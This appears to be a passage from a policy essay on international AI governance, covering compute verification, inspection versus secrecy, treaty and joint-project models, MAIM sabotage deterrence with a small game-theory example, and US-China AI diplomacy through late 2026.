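To hide a large training run, a developer would have to falsify the log well enough to pass the test, or keep the chips out of the inspectors' sight. Shavit's method works less well now than when he proposed it, because developers now do much of their training by having the model attempt tasks and rewarding good attempts. A chip doing this behaves a lot like a chip serving a model to customers, so inspectors would have to examine far more of a data centre's daily activity.

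International nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that visiting declared sites is not enough. They inspected its nuclear plants throughout the 1980s but discovered its large undeclared enrichment programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. Many states then agreed to more intrusive inspections. The physicist Jürgen Altmann, in a talk that Tomasik summarises, wanted inspections of nanotechnology at any time and in any place, but few governments have ever accepted such inspections of their own military laboratories.

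Whistleblowers can reveal violations that can't be detected by observing buildings. The West learned the true scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. By then the Soviet Union had been violating the Biological Weapons Convention for about fifteen years. A large secret training run might be discovered sooner, because hundreds of AI company employees would know about it and some would be alarmed. Beijing's limits on foreign travel by leading AI researchers would make such disclosure harder, whatever the reason for them.

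Research is the hardest thing to limit and perhaps the most important. A draft agreement published by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in November 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 used, and require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. But Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. If that continued for three years, a training run at the legal limit could match one that would have needed about 23 times as much compute at the start, which is enough to produce a model like GPT-4. The draft therefore also restricts some research, which would mean policing work that mathematicians and programmers can do on a laptop.

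### Disclosure and secrecy

Inspection also creates a risk for the country that allows it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that states seldom reach agreements because monitoring thorough enough to catch cheating also reveals enough to help an enemy attack. An inspector's list of every Chinese data centre would also help an American officer choose targets. AI is also easier to copy than a missile, and an inspector who read the log of a training run would learn the methods that made the model good.

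The problem is worse for the side that is ahead, because it has more to lose from sharing. Trump said after his September summit with Xi that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He estimated the American lead at a year or more.

Engineers may be able to reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. In experiments on nuclear disarmament, they have built devices that measure a warhead and show only a green or red light, so the inspector learns whether it is genuine but not how it works. A chip could similarly report how much computing it had done without revealing the model. But both countries would have to trust the chip, and Chinese officials would have good reason to wonder what else an American-designed one was recording. Nobody has tested such a system between hostile governments at close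 to the necessary scale.

How much checking an agreement needs depends on what the governments fear. In a trust dilemma, imperfect checks might be enough, but if a government still expected to gain from cheating, the checks would have to be good enough to catch it early.

### Treaties, joint projects and who could block them

| Route | Who has to consent | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with an inspectorate | Washington, Beijing and the countries that make chips or chipmaking machines | 34 US senators, China's leaders, or a later president who withdraws |
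| Joint project that includes China | The same governments, and lawmakers who would pay for it | Either rival, or a Congress that refuses to share the technology |
| US-led allied project | Washington and its partners | Congress or an essential partner. China could not veto it but could race against it |
| Threatened sabotage | Nobody | The target, if it can hide its work, protect it or threaten to retaliate |

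In May 2023, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Such an agency would monitor the largest clusters and let companies keep building ordinary AI. In the United States, a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president can make a less formal agreement alone, but Congress would probably have to pass a law before inspectors could enter a private company's data centre. Even a ratified treaty might not last, since two presidents withdrew from the missile treaties.

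Limits on AI have some support in Congress. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, called in November 2026 for a pause in advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But one representative's support is far short of the 67 Senate votes needed to ratify a treaty if all senators vote.

A joint project would go further than inspection, because the rivals would build AGI together and neither could beat the other to it. The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. *Multinational AGI Consortium* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a version where a single international laboratory would do all the most advanced work and governments would stop everyone else from doing it. It applies the 1946 idea for controlling atomic energy to computing, and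 has the same attraction, since any large training run outside the laboratory would be a violation.

CERN is a weak precedent for the consortium. Its founding agreement rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, and nobody would gain much by stealing its research. CERN also never had to shut down national laboratories, whereas the consortium would have to close or absorb several of the most valuable companies in the world. China and the United States would have to put their best researchers in the same building, and governments that trusted each other enough to do that could probably rely on a treaty instead.

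In 2025 Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought suggested Intelsat as a more realistic model. The United States set up this satellite organisation with a small group of mostly Western countries in 1964. The American share was about 61% at first, which kept the United States in control. Other countries joined because they preferred a share in the only global system to none. Membership eventually passed 100 countries, and the American share fell. An AGI project on those lines could start without universal agreement and would give allies a stake in the result.

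The Soviet Union refused to join Intelsat and started its own satellite organisation in 1971. That did little harm, because two networks of communications satellites don't threaten each other. But a Chinese AGI project alongside an American-led one would be the race that MacAskill and Hadshar's model is supposed to prevent. The model is therefore better suited to sharing power among allies than to reaching a settlement with a rival.

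The same is true of the allied partnership Aschenbrenner proposed, in which a few democracies would build superintelligence together and then offer other countries its peaceful uses. He compared it to the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States worked together on the bomb. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, and it had to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Given that history, a partner that contributes chips or researchers would want a guarantee that a later Congress couldn't take back, and American law offers few.

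### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that deterrence could restrain states without a formal agreement. If one state came close to dominating the others through AI, they argued, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, because they would be at that state's mercy if it succeeded and might die with it if it lost control of the AI. Each state would know this and hold back. They called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described the position of the great powers.

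*Superintelligence Strategy* describes sabotage that could escalate in steps. Spies and hackers would first quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, a state could attack a data centre's power supply or cooling, and at the extreme it could bomb the building. The paper urges governments to spell out these steps in advance, keep large data centres away from cities and allow enough inspection to prevent mistaken attacks. It also opposes a Manhattan Project for AGI, arguing that China would see it being built and respond.

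In the worked example from the game-theory models, when the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state gets 3 from mutual restraint and an average of 4 from racing alone. Suppose its rival detects and stops the project with probability x, and that a stopped project leaves each state with 1. Racing alone is then worth an average of 4 − 3x, so the threat deters the state only if x is greater than a third.

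The rival also has to be willing to carry out the threat. If it does nothing, it gets −0.5. Sabotage gives it 1 if the matter ends there, but suppose sabotage leads, with probability w, to a war worth −5 to both sides. Its average payoff from sabotage is then 1 − 6w, so it should strike only if w is below a quarter. A greater danger of war makes the threat of sabotage more frightening to the racer but less believable. Real governments don't know any of these numbers, so they would have to guess how frightening and how believable the threat is.

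Critics have attacked both parts. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) focuses on detection. It argues that chips and data centres are only rough signs of progress, so a state that relied on them could miss a breakthrough in methods or attack a project that was nowhere near one. Peter Wildeford's *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) argues that there is no clear threshold at which an attack would be justified, and that sabotage might delay a project only briefly. During the Cold War, by contrast, a nuclear attack would have been obvious.

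RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also doubted the comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, so a state content with the status quo can safely do nothing. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival succeeds, which rewards acting early on uncertain information. Katzke and Futerman raised the same concern when they argued that a race could start a war.

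Past attacks give the critics some support. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq hid its nuclear work and spent more on it. American bombers hit Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, and the following spring the two countries were at war. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. China has several hundred warheads, which an American president would have to consider before bombing a data centre there.

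Defenders of MAIM can answer that they aren't recommending war. They argue that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes about it, so it is safer to agree on the signals beforehand. Hendrycks and colleagues also identified AI that carries out AI research with hardly any human involvement as a more specific danger sign. That is better than watching for "superintelligence", but companies already use AI for much of this work, and the change from helping to leading may be gradual.

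MAIM is most convincing as a reason for caution about an open state project, since a visible national effort would give a rival a target and a deadline. It is less convincing as a stable arrangement. It also leaves open what happens after the delay, because sabotage can postpone a superintelligence but can't make it controllable. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, VOA reported.

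### Diplomacy between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* The specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would accomplish.

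China's commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Those talks also covered tariffs and farm goods. Officials in both countries have a reason to keep them going, but either side could suspend them over a dispute unrelated to AI.

Xi then visited Washington. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would cover AI in general, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Xinhua (2026), in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, reported much the same terms but did not use the name "Super Intelligence Dialogue". It also reported that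 the next round would take place in November. The two governments also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

Trump ruled out anything stronger. On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later, when the AI companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House, he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

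By November his administration was describing the talks more ambitiously. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Six days later the Commerce Department issued its rule on renting chips abroad, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

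Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. No written statement from the talks included this agreement.

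Trump announced that same day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, a change of tone from September. But he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November round separately from the summit.

| Type of step | What existed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Talks | A first session in September, a further round due in November, and a promise of joint guardrails |
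| Crisis channels | An agreement to create one for AI incidents, and a planned memorandum between the armed forces |
| Political pledges | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (Biden and Xi, 2024) and human involvement in major military operations (Bessent's account of Shenzhen) |
| Binding limits on developing AI | None |

The Shenzhen pledge goes further than the November 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi because it covers more than nuclear weapons, but neither government has given the details that would show how much further. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike, and notes that the Chinese account named no limits on military systems. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, officers under pressure could come to depend on a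 machine's recommendations. A person would then still be involved, but would mostly approve what the machine recommended. The pledge concerns how armies use AI, so both countries could keep it and still race to build AGI.

Crisis channels have a better record than such a modest measure might suggest. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous, and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty that August. The two governments evidently found it easier to start with communication, though the hotline didn't cause the treaty. A channel could be especially useful for AI, since a rogue program in one country's networks might look like an attack by the other. But it works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from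 his American counterpart.

Limits may not follow soon. In NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, Zhu Feng, a scholar at Nanjing University, called Shenzhen the friendliest meeting of the year but said it would not change America's choice of strategic competition. One analyst in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* also thought Trump had less room to deliver on his promises after the Democrats won Congress. The next meeting was due at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

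Britain wants to widen the talks. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to use its G20 presidency to reach an AI "pact" in Manchester in November 2027, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which relays a Politico report. One person familiar with the plan compared the approach to a coalition of the willing. Burnham would still need US and Chinese approval, and few people know what the pact would contain.

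### Two governments or a dozen companies

Tomasik prefers a race between governments to one among a dozen private developers. The smaller number of rivals supports this preference, since two governments form only one pair that could fall into mutual suspicion, while twelve developers form 66. Governments can also make binding promises and send inspectors. Competing companies that agreed to slow down together might be breaking antitrust law.

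But because governments have armies, a state that loses a race to AGI might fear for its survival, whereas a company that loses to another company loses money. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, greater enmity can cancel the benefit of having fewer teams. The last decade of arms control also gives little reason to expect two governments to agree easily just because there are only two of them.

Tomasik's comparison also leaves out the current situation in the United States and China, where governments negotiate but private companies build the technology. He came close to this point when he remarked that governments might be able to impose moratoria on private developers once they recognised the problem. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 worked in roughly this way. Governments agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals made by private firms, and each government then enforced the limits at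 home. The firms expected to sell substitutes, which helped a great deal, but an AI company told to stop would have no substitute to sell.

An agreement could be easier to verify if private companies, rather than states, ran the AI projects. International inspectors regularly enter civilian nuclear plants but not the weapons laboratories of the nuclear powers. A commercial data centre has customers, outside investors and employees who can change jobs, and its owner might accept inspections as a condition of a permit. If the state took over the data centre for a secret defence project, officials would have strong reasons to keep inspectors out.
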